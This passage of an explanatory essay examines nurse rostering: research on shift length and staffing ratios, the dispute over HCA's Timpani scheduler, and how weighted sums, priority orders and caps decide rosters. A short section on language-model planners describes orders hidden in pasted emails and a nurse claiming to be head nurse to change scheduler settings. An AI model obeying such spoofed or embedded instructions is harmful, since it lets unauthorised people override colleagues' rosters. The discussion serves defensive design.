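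Both surveys cover a single point in time, so neither can establish what caused what. A constant staff shortage, for example, may both keep nurses late and leave patients waiting. Stimpfel and colleagues adjusted for staffing, but they couldn't link individual patients to the nurses who cared for them. They also couldn't tell whether a nurse who chose 12-hour shifts would have been less exhausted working eight hours on more days.

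Daily records leave it unclear whether long shifts lead to more incidents. Dall'Ora, Ejebu and colleagues (2023), in *Nursing 12-Hour Shifts and Patient Incidents in Mental Health and Community Hospitals*, matched 898,143 shifts on 49 English wards to incidents on the same ward and day. Incidents rose sharply once more than about 70% of shifts lasted 12 hours or longer, but the rise disappeared when they left out one ward with an exceptionally high rate of violence against staff. Long shifts and reported incidents also both became more common over the three years studied, perhaps for unrelated reasons.

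Newer evidence hasn't settled the matter. *The Impact of 12‐Hour Versus 8‐Hour Shifts* (Othman, Najm and Zimbudzi, 2026), a review published in October, found only five studies that compared the two shift lengths in intensive care. Nurses generally preferred 12-hour rosters, but the results on fatigue and burnout conflicted. Emotional exhaustion fell after a unit in Wales moved to 12-hour shifts, but in Poland it was higher among nurses who worked them.

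On this evidence, a hospital has better grounds for getting nurses home on time than for taking 12-hour shifts away from those who want them. Stimpfel and colleagues recommend limiting nurses to 12 hours of work in any 24 and 60 in a week, and letting them refuse overtime without punishment. A scheduler can apply the limits to planned hours, but when a nurse stays late, her next shift may come too soon unless the hospital enters her actual finishing time into the scheduler.

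### Where nurses and patients both gain

Nurses and patients both benefit when nurses go home on time and when wards keep experienced staff. Saville and colleagues describe a cycle in which understaffing makes nurses leave, which worsens the understaffing. Filling the gap with agency nurses saves lives compared with leaving the shift short, but the researchers estimate that it saves 62% fewer than permanent staff would. If a permanent nurse stays because the ward grants her fixed days for childcare, her patients may also benefit. A scheduler that scores one month at a time and counts agency nurses the same as permanent ones would not account for the effect on retention or the difference in lives saved.

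Letting staff help make the roster may also improve cover. The review *Nurses' experiences and preferences around shift patterns* reports lower sickness absence after workplaces introduced participatory scheduling. The financial gain from lower absence may be modest, however. Saville and colleagues put the saving from eliminating understaffing at 1.4% of the extra staff costs, though they had no figures for burnout or turnover costs.

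### Putting the minimum into law

A legal minimum nurse-to-patient ratio takes part of the decision away from the hospital. In July 2016, the Australian state of Queensland introduced minimum ratios for adult medical and surgical wards in 27 public hospitals. The law requires an average of one nurse for every four patients on morning and afternoon shifts and one for every seven at night (Aiken, McHugh and colleagues, 2021, *RN4CAST Australia*). A scheduler can treat such a ratio as a hard constraint, which it will not break to grant a nurse's request or meet a manager's budget.

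*Effects of nurse-to-patient ratio legislation on nurse staffing and patient mortality* (McHugh, Aiken and colleagues, 2021) compared these hospitals with 28 others before the law and two years after it, using records of about 489,000 patients. The odds of dying within 30 days fell by 11% in the hospitals with ratios and rose by 7% in the others, though the rise could be chance. Each reduction of one patient per nurse was associated with 7% lower odds of death. The researchers also estimate that shorter stays and fewer readmissions saved more than twice the cost of the extra nurses.

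This study is stronger evidence than a survey because it follows hospitals through a deliberate change and compares them with others that had no such change. But it isn't a randomised trial. The staffing figures came from questionnaires that only about three in ten nurses returned, and Queensland Health, which had introduced the ratios, helped pay for the study. Nurses seem to have benefited too. Aiken and colleagues report that having one fewer patient per nurse was associated with 7% lower odds of burnout.

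The objection that wards differ too much for a single legal ratio supports setting higher targets above the legal minimum, not abolishing it. All nine hospitals that Morioka and colleagues studied were in Japan's top staffing tier for general wards, with one nurse for every seven patients, yet patients did worse when a ward fell below its own usual level. A ratio that counts nurses without considering their experience also allows a shift staffed entirely by novices, so the scheduler still needs skill-mix rules.

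Hospitals may also ignore the law. South Korea requires two nurses for every five patients, but only 63% of its larger hospitals complied in 2013, according to *Association between the bed-to-nurse ratio and 30-day post-discharge mortality*.

A hospital also needs enough nurses to meet its ratio. Saville and colleagues cite a vacancy rate of 10.6% for registered nurses in England. A hospital that can't recruit has to meet its ratio by refusing more requests, asking for more overtime, hiring agency nurses or closing beds. Patients then get the minimum staffing, but the permanent nurses may lose days off.

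## What managers control, and the dispute over HCA's Timpani

A legal ratio sets a minimum, but managers decide how many nurses to hire, how far above the minimum to staff each shift, and what to give up when there aren't enough people. They make most of these decisions before the scheduler runs, so nurses see only the results.

### Where managers act

Managers first choose which scheduler to buy and what it is supposed to improve. In HealthExec's *AI takes on hospital staffing to help battle burnout*, an executive at Providence, an American chain with 52 hospitals, says scheduling software saves staff tens of thousands of hours a year. She also says it cut costs without affecting patient care, and that a nurse who has to pick up a child can now ask for eight-hour shifts instead of twelve. These are the buyer's own claims, and effects on patients are much harder to measure than hours and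 costs.

Managers then configure the program, including which requests are binding, and set the budget and the number of nurses each shift requires. Suppose a ward requires six nurses every night, which makes 168 night shifts over 28 nights. If a manager lowers the requirement to five, the staff have 28 fewer night shifts to cover. The scheduler can grant more requests and the hospital may save money, but patients have one fewer nurse every night. Coverage would look complete in both cases because the manager sets the required number.

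Nurses have fought over who sets that number. At one hospital, members of National Nurses United, the largest American union of registered nurses, objected to letting a program called Clairvia determine how much care patients needed. They were preparing to picket when management said in a memo that only a registered nurse could make the final decision.

After the scheduler produces a roster, a manager approves it or makes a change, called an override. Overrides can favour anyone: a manager might let a nurse attend a wedding, or take back a day off because the ward is short-staffed. But the manager needs permission, time to notice the problem, and another nurse who can work the shift.

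### Ward managers and head office

Ward managers and head office have different reasons to override a roster. A ward manager knows her staff's circumstances better than head office does, and if a nurse resigns over her shifts, the manager has to cover them. Head office can see which wards have nurses to spare and move those nurses to wards that are short. It can also apply the same rules everywhere, which makes it harder for a ward manager to favour her friends.

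Suppose a ward manager wants a sixth nurse tonight because two confused patients keep trying to get out of bed, but head office has budgeted for five. If only head office can change that number, she still approves the roster and chooses which five nurses work, but she can no longer decide how many do, which is the decision that matters most to those two patients.

### How HCA describes Timpani

HCA Healthcare, the largest hospital chain in the United States, built its scheduler, Timpani, with the data company Palantir. Two HCA managers explained it at a Palantir customer event, and Becker's Hospital Review reported their account in *How HCA Healthcare, Palantir use data to generate nurses' schedules*. Each nurse's profile lists the roles she can perform and her scheduling preferences. The software combines the profiles with forecasts of patient numbers to generate a roster, which a manager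 reviews. HCA says that making a schedule used to take 10 to 20 hours a month and now takes one.

An hour gives a manager little time for a careful review. If she looked at each of the 840 cells in a thirty-nurse roster, she would have about four seconds per cell. She doesn't need to check them all, but she needs the software to show her where the problems are.

HCA Healthcare's *Innovative Nurse Scheduling Solutions Transforming Patient Care* (April 2025) gives a fuller account. It reports that Timpani launched at nine sites in 2023, had about 7,000 daily users, and was expected to reach more than 100 sites by the end of 2025. It credits the platform to HCA's own staff and doesn't mention Palantir. It says the developers consulted nurses, who wanted the mix of experience and licences on each shift to come first. Ben Spears, who leads the product's development, acknowledged that no schedule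 could be perfect for everyone and said his team tried to meet the needs of "the whole department".

HCA also reported that Timpani had met 98% of nurses' requests for particular days off. This is the only figure in the article that measures whether nurses got what they wanted. HCA did not give the number of requests, the hospitals or months they came from, or the rate before Timpani.

According to HCA, local staff keep control of the roster. A nurse coordinator in a neonatal intensive care unit uses Timpani to create her team's schedules and can change them from her phone. A director at the same hospital promised nurses worried about machine errors that she would review the schedules herself. The article doesn't report how often reviewers change the schedules.

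The phone app also alerts nurses when a unit needs extra help, so they can volunteer for more shifts. Spears wants to use Timpani's records to recognise "outstanding colleagues" who take on additional shifts or help on other units. Managers could then influence what nurses request, as well as which requests are granted. A nurse who can't take on extra work because she has small children may never be recognised this way, even if she does her job as well as her colleagues.

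### What nurses say about it

National Nurses United describes Timpani differently. In an April 2026 press release, *Union nurses to protest Palantir and HCA collaboration at Frist Gala*, the union accuses HCA of using the system to move staffing decisions from local managers to a central office in Nashville. One HCA nurse fears that the company will use AI to justify further staffing cuts, and wants it to hire more nurses instead. The union argues that HCA can afford to do so, given its $6.8 billion in profits in 2025.

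Some of the union's objections would remain even if every nurse got the shifts she wanted. It opposes Palantir's work for American immigration authorities and the Israeli defence ministry, and it worries about what happens to patients' data.

The campaign grew over the following months. On August 27, nurses and their supporters rallied and stopped traffic in several American cities (Alvarez, *'Purge Palantir!'*, 2026). In Austin, they marched to the offices of a venture capital firm (KWBU, *Nurses in Austin join nationwide protest against AI firm Palantir's role*, 2026). In October, Twenter reported complaints about ignored shift preferences and staffing at multiple locations (*HCA nurses raise questions over AI-enabled scheduling tool*, 2026).

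In November, the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, published *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026). The report opens with a nurse called Susan, who arrives for a 7 p.m. shift that she had asked not to work. All week she has looked for someone with the power to override the scheduler and found nobody. Wells and Park created Susan by combining the experiences of several real nurses, so her story can't establish that all of this happened to one person or that nobody at a particular hospital could change the roster.

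In Wells and Park's research, nurses reported that Timpani had scheduled them for six shifts in a row, ignored requests for leave, and once left an intensive care unit severely understaffed, according to 格隆汇's *研究：部分工会护士反映医院AI工具可能在"帮倒忙"* (2026), a short Chinese news report. Wells and Park held eight focus groups with 16 registered nurses from six states, and a workshop with about 60 nurses. All the nurses belonged to National Nurses United. Wells and Park acknowledge that the sample is too small to show how common these experiences are or to compare types of hospital.

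HCA replied that the opinions of 16 union members can't measure how well the software works, and that Timpani has saved nurse managers a great deal of time. The first point is fair in that 16 members can't show how often problems occur. The union's affiliate represents nurses at only 19 HCA hospitals, while HCA says more than 130 use Timpani. But one well-documented case would be enough to show that the software can produce a dangerous shift and that the review can miss it.

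The time saved doesn't address the complaints, since it benefits managers first. HCA's figures for the time saved are also hard to reconcile. In 2025, HCA credited Timpani with saving nursing leaders "hundreds of hours" since its launch. If each ward saved even nine hours a month, as the earlier claim implies, a handful of wards would have saved that much in a year.

Press coverage made the nurses' claims sound more general than they were. El Financiero ran Bloomberg's story on the report in Spanish as *IA 'esclaviza' a enfermeras en Estados Unidos* (2026), with a headline about AI "enslaving" nurses in the United States by making them work six shifts in a row. Nurses from HCA facilities across the country planned to protest next in Tampa on December 2 to demand that the company end its contracts with Palantir. They believe the software is meant to cut staffing, according to WGCU's *Nurses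 from HCA facilities to protest use of Palantir app* (2026).

### How both sides could be right

HCA's 98% covers requests not to work on particular days. It says nothing about which shifts a nurse works on the other days.

A nurse who prefers day shifts might ask for the 1st, 8th and 15th off. Timpani could grant all three requests and schedule her for six nights in a row, from the 2nd to the 7th. She would be exhausted by the end, but she would still count as a complete success in HCA's figure.

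A limit on weekly hours wouldn't necessarily prevent this. If the week starts on Sunday, a nurse with three 12-hour shifts a week can work Thursday, Friday and Saturday, then Sunday, Monday and Tuesday. That makes six shifts in a row, with only three in each week. To prevent this, the hospital needs a separate limit on consecutive shifts, like the five-shift limit in Taiwan.

The 98% is also less impressive than it sounds because nurses ordinarily have several days off a week. A nurse who works three days a week would get a particular day off about 57% of the time (four days in seven) even if the roster ignored her requests. Timpani's figure is far higher, but HCA hasn't shown that it is better than what head nurses achieved by hand.

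The complaint about ignored leave requests is harder to reconcile with the figure, but a small failure rate can affect many people. If 10,000 nurses each made two requests a month, a 98% success rate would mean 400 refusals a month. HCA published the figure before most of the hospitals now using Timpani adopted it, so the rate may have changed since. A nurse may also get the day off in the published roster, then lose it when someone falls ill.

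A high success rate can result from thin staffing. If a manager lowers the number of nurses required each night from six to five, one more nurse can be off. The scheduler could then grant nearly every request while patients on the ward wait longer for help. If the hospital also cut its workforce to match, there would be no extra days off to grant.

The two sides may also mean different things by control. Scheduling means assigning nurses to shifts weeks ahead, while staffing means deciding how many nurses a unit needs, often the same day. HCA calls Timpani a platform for both. Local managers could review every schedule, as HCA describes, while an office in Nashville decides how many nurses each unit gets, as the union claims.

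### What data would settle the dispute

HCA could settle much of this with its own records. To show how well schedules follow nurses' preferences, it would need to publish how often nurses got the shifts and days off they asked for, and how many shifts they worked in a row. The figures should cover the roster nurses actually worked, ward by ward, because a good average can hide a ward where almost nobody gets a weekend off.

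The most useful staffing record is the number of nurses required on each shift before and after Timpani arrived, along with the number of patients and how ill they were. If the required number fell while patients' needs stayed the same, this would support the union's claim, though managers, not the software, would be responsible for lowering it. If the requirement stayed the same but more shifts fell below it, the cause could be a bad roster, too few nurses or more nurses off sick.

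A record of overrides would show who controls the roster in practice if it included the changes that ward managers asked for and couldn't make. A low number of overrides could mean that the rosters were good, that managers had no time to check them, or that managers had given up trying to change them.

HCA introduced Timpani in waves, so researchers could make a better comparison, between hospitals that already had it and those still waiting for it during the same months. If HCA started with its best-run hospitals, this comparison would make the software look more effective than it was, so researchers would also need to consider each hospital's earlier results.

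Nurses can't make these comparisons without HCA's records. National Nurses United complains that HCA hospitals have refused to tell nurses how far the cooperation with Palantir extends or how the hospitals protect staff and patient data. Becker's Hospital Review's *Why some nurses see AI as workplace 'surveillance'* reports that nurses at 17 HCA hospitals have secured protections on AI.

Even full records wouldn't settle why there are too few nurses. HCA attributes this to an industry-wide shortage, but Wells and Park call the shortage a myth and blame cost-cutting. The scheduler takes the number of nurses as given, so finding the best roster for the current staff doesn't show whether the hospital could have hired more.

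### Requests and orders in the same conversation

Timpani keeps a nurse's preferences in her profile. A scheduler run through a language model could receive both her requests and her manager's instructions as ordinary messages, which would make the two easier to confuse.

Chen, Hu and Luo (2026) tested MAPLE, their language-model planner, on 15 planning problems with invented data, including rosters, delivery routes and the allocation of computing resources. Each problem began with one request, followed by twelve updates. In the rostering updates, a request for a day off arrives in the same stream of messages as an instruction to raise the fairness penalty, the number of points a roster loses for sharing work unevenly.

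On a ward, these messages should come from people with different powers. Suppose Ruth has worked more nights than her colleagues. She is entitled to ask for Friday off. If she could also raise the fairness penalty, the scheduler would give higher priority to moving her nights to other people, and Anna might lose a day off she had already been promised.

MAPLE has no obvious way to prevent this. It handles an update using the new message, the earlier ones, the current plan and a history of accepted changes, but the formal description doesn't include who sent the message. Before accepting a change, MAPLE checks that the program runs and that its output has the right form, so an instruction from someone with no authority to give it could pass. Leaving out the sender is reasonable in a test with a single user, but a hospital would have to add permissions.

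MAPLE completed all 15 sequences. The next-best agent on problems with a single score completed only about half of the steps, but many of its failures came from a missing field in the output rather than a bad plan. When Chen and colleagues ignored such formatting errors, that agent's quality score rose from 0.50 to 0.76, compared with MAPLE's 0.95. MAPLE is better at following a long series of changes, but its lead is smaller than in the headline result.

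The experiments also revealed a risk that no permission system would remove. When the researchers took away MAPLE's fixed building blocks and let the language model write more of the program itself, 140 of 720 results broke a rule or were otherwise invalid. In a delivery problem, the model left out the check that each vehicle drives only one route. On a ward, a similar mistake could drop the rule against working two shifts in a day without any manager choosing to.

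### Whose instructions the model follows

Companies that make language models publish rules about whose instructions take priority. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec put the company's highest-level rules first, then instructions from the developer who builds a product with the model, then instructions from the user. Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, gives the most trust to Anthropic, then usually to "operators", the businesses that deploy the model, and then to users. It compares an operator to a fairly trusted employer, whose reasonable instructions an employee would follow without asking why.

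When a hospital sets up an assistant for its staff, the hospital is the developer or operator and a nurse is a user. In most conflicts between their instructions, the hospital's come first. For example, if the hospital tells the assistant not to change staffing numbers or discuss other people's requests, the assistant should refuse when a nurse asks it to do either.

Under Anthropic's constitution, an operator such as the hospital can restrict what the model does for users but can't turn it against their basic interests. The model should tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't say why, so that they can look for help elsewhere. It also shouldn't deceive them in ways that harm them. The hospital's assistant could therefore decline to explain why the nurse has to work at Easter, but it shouldn't tell her that everyone else's request was refused too if it knows that several colleagues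 got the day off.

These protections help her understand her situation, but they don't guarantee her Easter off. If Anna and Ruth both ask the assistant for the same Sunday off, both are users, and neither document has a rule for whose plans matter more. The choice has to come from the scheduler's weights or the hospital's instructions.

If head office writes the assistant's instructions and a ward manager types her requests into the chat, she is a user, just as the nurses are. Anthropic's constitution allows an operator to give some users authority over particular matters, so head office could let ward managers change the required number of nurses and let nurses change only their own requests. Unless it does, the model has little reason to give a ward manager's instruction more authority than a nurse's.

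A nurse has even less influence if only the planner uses the assistant. The planner may paste her emailed request into the chat. Under the Model Spec, instructions inside quoted text or attached files have no authority by default, so the model should treat "I must have Friday off" as information about what she wants. This protects the roster from orders hidden in emails, but it also means the planner decides how much weight the model gives her request.

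Both companies revise these documents, and models don't always follow them. A hospital would be safer enforcing permissions in the scheduler itself, where each person's login determines what they can change. Otherwise, a nurse might get the fairness penalty raised by typing that she is the head nurse.

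## How competing aims are combined into one score

A scheduler combines its penalties, including the fairness penalty that Ruth might want to raise, in a weighted sum. Böðvarsdóttir, Smet and colleagues (2020) report in *Achieving compromise solutions in nurse rostering by using automatically estimated acceptance thresholds* that most research on nurse rostering uses this method, though several researchers and practitioners have criticised it.

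Suppose a planner has three finished rosters for the same month. The cost is what the ward pays for overtime and agency nurses.

| Roster | Short-staffed hours | Refused requests | Cost (thousands of euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| B | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Roster A covers every shift cheaply by leaving eight requests unmet. Roster B leaves only two requests unmet, but the ward is short-staffed for eight hours. Roster C also leaves two unmet, and fills the gaps with paid agency nurses.

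One roster dominates another if it is at least as good on every aim and better on at least one. None of these three dominates another, so someone has to decide whether the nurses, the patients or the budget should lose out.

### Adding up the penalties

For these three aims, the weighted sum is:

S = w₁h + w₂r + w₃c

A roster's score is S = w₁h + w₂r + w₃c, where h is the number of short-staffed hours, r is the number of refused requests and c is the cost in thousands of euros. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are the points added for each hour, request and thousand euros, and a lower score is better. If all three weights are 1, roster A scores (1 × 0) + (1 × 8) + (1 × 2) = 10.

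| Weights (w₁, w₂, w₃) | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 10 | 12 | 7 | C |
| 1, 1, 3 | 14 | 16 | 17 | A |
| 0.5, 2, 3 | 22 | 14 | 19 | B |

The rosters are the same in every row, but each of them wins once.

A real ward has more aims, so its formula has more terms: S = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ, where n is the number of aims and each f measures how far the roster falls short on one of them. Burke, Li and Qu give the weights for nine aims in a Dutch intensive care unit with 16 nurses in *Pareto-Based Optimization for Multi-objective Nurse Scheduling*. A split weekend or a single working day between days off adds 1,000 points to the score. Too little time off after a run of shifts adds 100, too many working days in a week adds 10, and an awkward change from one kind of shift to another adds 5.

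An f can itself be a mixture, like the preference costs at the UK hospital. In *A Technique Based on Trade-off Maps to Visualise and Analyse Relationships* (2025), one preference number can combine the wishes of the nurse, the hospital and the patients. Someone has to weigh those wishes against each other before the formula applies its own weights.

The total can also hide a change in who benefits. Patel and colleagues compared two schedulers on a simulated unit with 14 staff. The first looked for the lowest total and reached 162.3 points. The second scored cost, patient care and staff satisfaction separately, and its most balanced roster totaled 161.3 points, which is slightly better. But that roster's penalty for failing patients was 100.4 instead of 75, while its penalty for staff dissatisfaction was 23.7 instead of 56.1.

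### Weights as exchange rates

With the weights (0.5, 2, 3), each short-staffed hour adds half a point to the score, each refused request adds 2 points, and each thousand euros of cost adds 3. One refused request therefore counts as much as four short-staffed hours, so the scheduler would leave the ward short-staffed for three hours to grant a request, but not for five. A thousand euros counts as much as six short-staffed hours.

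Only the ratios between the weights matter. Doubling all three would double every score and leave the winner unchanged.

A weight can be easier to judge when it is expressed as a price. Roster C costs €3,000 more than A and avoids six refusals, or €500 per refusal. It also costs €3,000 more than B and avoids eight short-staffed hours, or €375 per hour. C therefore scores best if a granted request is weighted at more than €500 and a fully staffed hour at more than €375.

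The weights (1, 1, 1) value an hour of ward cover and a request at €1,000 each, so C wins easily. The weights (1, 1, 3) value each at about €333, so C is too expensive. The weights (0.5, 2, 3) value a request at about €667 but an hour at only €167, so C beats A and loses to B. A manager who would readily enter 0.5 as a weight might hesitate if asked whether covering an hour on the ward was worth more than €167.

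Böðvarsdóttir and colleagues cite two objections to weighted sums from the theory of decision-making: they can produce lopsided results, and they assume that any aim can be traded for any other. The simple formula also adds no more points for the eighth short-staffed hour than for the first.

A formula can penalize large failures disproportionately. In the Yamanashi scheduler, Nabeshima and colleagues square the size of many violations. If one shift is two nurses short, the penalty is 4. If two shifts are each one nurse short, the total is 1 + 1 = 2, so spreading the shortage out gives a better score. Gains on other aims can still offset a shortage, but each additional nurse missing from a shift requires a larger gain.

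### Units and ranges

Suppose a hospital uses the weights (1, 1, 1), but someone enters the cost in euros instead of thousands of euros. Roster A now scores 2,008, B scores 2,010 and C scores 5,002. The winner changes from C to A, although the weights haven't changed, because one euro now counts as much as one short-staffed hour. Changing the cost weight to 0.001 would fix the problem, but a manager who checked only the original weights might think the formula treated all three aims equally.

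Normalisation removes the units by putting every aim on a scale from 0 to 1. Ghorbani-Moghadam and Khalili-Amirabadi give the usual formula:

normalised value = (value − lowest value) ÷ (highest value − lowest value)

In the example, short-staffed hours range from 0 to 8, refused requests from 2 to 8 and cost from 2 to 5. Roster A has the best value for hours and cost and the worst for requests, so it becomes (0, 1, 0). Roster B becomes (1, 0, 0) and C becomes (0, 0, 1). With equal weights, all three score 1, so the scheduler cannot rank them by score.

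These ranges come from the three rosters, but other ranges would also be reasonable. The planner could measure short-staffed hours against the worst month on record, refused requests against all requests nurses made, or cost against the ward's spending limit. Each row below changes one range and keeps the weights equal.

| Range changed | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | Tie |
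| Hours: 0 to 40 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | B |
| Requests: 2 to 32 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | A |
| Cost: 2 to 17 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | C |

A wider range makes the same failure look smaller. Eight short-staffed hours get the worst possible score on a scale that ends at 8, but are only a fifth of the way up a scale that ends at 40. Choosing the range is therefore a value judgement about how bad those eight hours are, even though it looks like a technical setting.

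A roster that nobody would choose can also change which roster wins. Roster D has 40 short-staffed hours, eight refused requests and a cost of €5,000, so the other three all dominate it. But if the scheduler takes its ranges from the rosters on the list, adding D extends the range for hours to 40, and B wins.

Ghorbani-Moghadam and Khalili-Amirabadi set their ranges by optimising each aim separately, so the ranges at least reflect what the hospital could achieve. British government guidance, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, recommends swing weighting, where each weight reflects both the aim's general importance and the gap between the best and worst options. The planner would be asked to choose between cutting short-staffed hours from eight to zero, refused requests from eight to two, or costs from €5,000 to €2,000. She could think that six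 fewer refused requests matter most this month, even if she believes safety matters more in general.

### Strict priority

A strict priority order avoids exchange rates between aims. The scheduler keeps only the rosters that do best on the first aim, uses the second aim to choose among those, and so on down the list.

Suppose the order is staffing, requests, cost. Rosters A and C have no short-staffed hours, so B is eliminated. C refuses two requests and A refuses eight, so C wins without the scheduler comparing costs. If cost comes second and requests third, A wins. In this example, the winning roster is always the worst of the three on the aim ranked last. C wins whenever cost is last, A whenever requests are last, and B whenever staffing is last.

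The order applies however small the difference on the first aim. If roster C had a single short-staffed hour, a scheduler that put staffing first would choose roster A, refusing six more requests to avoid that hour. Böðvarsdóttir and colleagues say that a higher target becomes "infinitely more important" than a lower one.

*Continuity-First Lexicographic Optimization for Home-Care Resource Allocation* (Kieu, Do and To, 2026) compared a strict order of priorities with a published weighted sum on 48 invented home-care problems. The strict order first kept down the number of different carers each patient saw, then limited overtime, then matched carers to the visits that suited them. It improved both continuity and overtime in 42 of the 48 problems and made neither worse in any, but its matches were worse in all 48, by a median of 6.3%.

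Some of this difference comes from the particular weights. When Kieu and colleagues raised the weights for continuity and overtime from 1 to 8, the weighted sum gave the same results as the strict order in 25 cases, up from none. Since the scores are whole numbers with upper limits, much larger weights with enormous gaps between them would reproduce the strict order in every case, but a manager can check a ranked list more easily than a set of huge numbers.

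Ranking the aims strictly also required little trade-off between the first two. Swapping them changed the result in only three cases, where avoiding one extra carer took one more unit of overtime. Conflicts on hospital wards may be sharper than in these invented problems.

Under this method, whoever ranks the aims has most of the power. Böðvarsdóttir and colleagues worked with planners from two Danish wards to rank 13 targets. Limiting the use of float nurses, who fill gaps across wards, came first. High-priority requests came second, overtime sixth, the total share of requests granted eighth, and avoiding single working days between days off last. A nurse who can mark her request as high priority therefore moves it from eighth place to second, ahead of overtime.

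### Caps

Ghorbani-Moghadam and Khalili-Amirabadi cap the total shortage. They recommend caps when managers can say how much shortage they would tolerate but can't name "one universal exchange rate" between shortage and everything else.

Suppose the manager allows at most four short-staffed hours and asks for the lowest cost. The cap rules out B, and A is cheaper than C, so A wins. If she asks for the fewest refused requests instead, C wins.

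An aim that is neither capped nor optimised does not affect the scheduler's choice. The scheduler chose A for its low cost, and would have done so even if A had meant refusing 80 requests instead of eight. The manager could add a second cap of five refused requests, which would leave only C.

Small changes to a cap can have large effects. With caps of seven short-staffed hours and five refused requests, C is the only roster allowed. If the manager raises the first cap to eight hours, B is allowed too. The scheduler picks B because it is cheaper, and the ward goes from no short-staffed hours to eight. The manager may have meant eight hours as an emergency limit, but the scheduler will use all eight to save money.

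The scheduler may even accept a shortage that saves no money. With a cap of eight hours on the shortage and no cap on requests, A and B tie as the cheapest rosters. A scheduler that only checks the cap and minimizes cost could return B, although A costs the same and has no shortage. Ghorbani-Moghadam and Khalili-Amirabadi prevent this by adding a second step that minimizes the shortage among the rosters with the lowest cost.

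Caps can also soften a strict order. Böðvarsdóttir and colleagues give each target a threshold, the worst value that the ward would accept. The scheduler tries to meet the first threshold, locks in the result and moves on to the next target, so it doesn't improve a target beyond its threshold at the expense of the others. If roster C had one short-staffed hour and the threshold was two, C would remain eligible and win on requests.

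But a threshold can matter as much as a weight. Of the original three rosters, C comes out best when staffing is compared first, then requests, then cost. If staffing only has to meet a threshold of eight hours, all three rosters pass, B and C tie on requests, and B wins because it costs less.

To avoid setting thresholds by hand, Böðvarsdóttir and colleagues estimated them from each month's data. For example, if a nurse asked for shifts that would leave her with a single working day between days off, the scheduler loosened her threshold for such days. They tested this on 12 four-week rosters from the two wards. When they left out requests, five to seven targets per roster were breached with simple thresholds, such as no isolated working days, compared with at most two with the estimated thresholds.

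This comparison favors the new method, as Böðvarsdóttir and colleagues partly acknowledge, because looser thresholds are easier to meet. In one test that included requests, there were 18 breaches for isolated working days under the simple thresholds and none under the estimated ones. But the estimated thresholds allowed up to 50 such days across the ward, so the nurses could have had more of them than under the simple thresholds. A more revealing problem with the simple thresholds was that some nurses got much worse rosters because the scheduler had granted a colleague's requests.

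Caps give power to whoever sets them, often a manager or a legislature. The scheduler can serve the people who benefit from the optimised aim only as far as the caps allow.

### Showing the planner a set of rosters

The scheduler can show the planner A, B and C and let her choose. It removes only dominated rosters, such as D, so it needs no weights. The planner can see that avoiding six refusals would cost €3,000 and decide whether that is worth it this month. The set can also contain rosters that no weighted sum would pick, including some that split a burden evenly.

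Burke and colleagues explain why a hospital might want this. The Dutch hospital had a general order of priority but did not mean to follow it strictly. It might accept a roster that broke one or two important rules if everything else was satisfactory.

One of the rosters that Burke and colleagues found for January had no split weekends or isolated working days, but 58 smaller violations. Another had 50 violations in all, including two for split weekends and one for an isolated day. By the hospital's weights, the first would score about 1,180 and the second about 3,720. A planner who saw both might still prefer the second if the nurses concerned didn't mind.

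But she would have to find them first. The scheduler produced an average of about 1,500 undominated rosters a month, and 2,287 for October. Reading 1,500 rosters at one minute each would take 25 hours. Böðvarsdóttir and colleagues argue that even choosing from a hundred is too demanding.

Some form of automatic selection therefore tends to return. Patel and colleagues say that a manager may select any undominated roster, but they highlight the "balanced" one, whose normalised scores differ least from each other. This rule favours rosters with similar scores, even if those scores are all bad. It would choose a roster with scores of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6 over one with 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7, though the second is far better on two aims and only slightly worse on the third. The rule doesn't distinguish between A, B and C, because each has one score of 1 and two of 0.

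A menu of rosters gives most of the power to the planner, who makes the final choice. She can use what she knows about her staff, or she can favour a friend and still truthfully say that the roster is undominated. An auditor could later try to work out the weights her choices imply.

Whoever decides which aims the scheduler considers also has power over the roster. If the scheduler leaves out cost, C dominates both of the others and is the only roster the planner sees. If it leaves out refused requests, only A remains, and if it leaves out short-staffed hours, only B does. In each case the planner would have no choice to make, and her screen would not show why.

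### When a rule is absolute

A hard constraint takes priority over every soft aim, because the scheduler rejects any roster that breaks it before comparing scores. This has the same effect as giving a breach an infinite penalty. If the ward bans short-staffed hours, the scheduler rejects roster B whatever the weights are.

A hard constraint on staffing requires the scheduler only to meet a minimum, whereas putting staffing first in a strict order requires it to find the best possible staffing. If the minimum is five nurses, the constraint fully protects patients from having fewer, but the scheduler gives no credit for a sixth unless another term in the formula rewards it.

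The protection also depends on translating the rule into the program correctly. *ASTOR* includes 15 rostering problems where the language model receives the weights and only has to translate the rules. The direct method failed on all 15, and methods that first build a program or a formal model failed on one to three. Some failures were rosters that broke hard constraints, and others were outputs that could not be scored. Almost every roster that passed had the best possible score, so the weights were rarely the problem.

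Hard constraints can also conflict with each other. Suppose the ward allows no short-staffed hours, at most two refused requests and at most €2,000 in extra costs. Each limit can be met on its own, but roster A breaks the limit on requests, B the limit on staffing and C the limit on cost. If these are the only possible rosters, a scheduler that follows the rules literally will return no roster, even though the ward still needs staff on Monday.

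When rules have to be relaxed, the way they are relaxed determines who loses. In the Yamanashi test rosters, the relaxed rules still rank above the aims that were soft from the start, with requests ahead of daily staffing. If the ward also refused to go over budget, a scheduler using this order would choose B over A, leaving the ward short-staffed for eight hours to avoid six more refused requests. If staffing came first, it would choose A.

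Patel and colleagues instead give breaches of hard constraints heavy penalties, so a large enough gain elsewhere in the score can outweigh a breach. One of their constraints is that nobody may work when unavailable, yet their balanced roster meets it only "in most cases". They also count a breach of the minimum rest between shifts as staff dissatisfaction, in the same score as an unwelcome shift length. This is a poor design when the minimum is a legal one, because a good total score doesn't excuse a hospital for running an illegal roster.

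The Danish scheduler avoids the deadlock by letting float nurses fill any gap in the minimum staffing. Patients keep their cover, and a manager can see the conflict in the number of nurses borrowed. In one of the 12 rosters, that number was 26 even when the scheduler had no target for granting optional requests, so refusing more of those requests would not have closed the gap.

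## Who chooses the weights, and how much the choice matters

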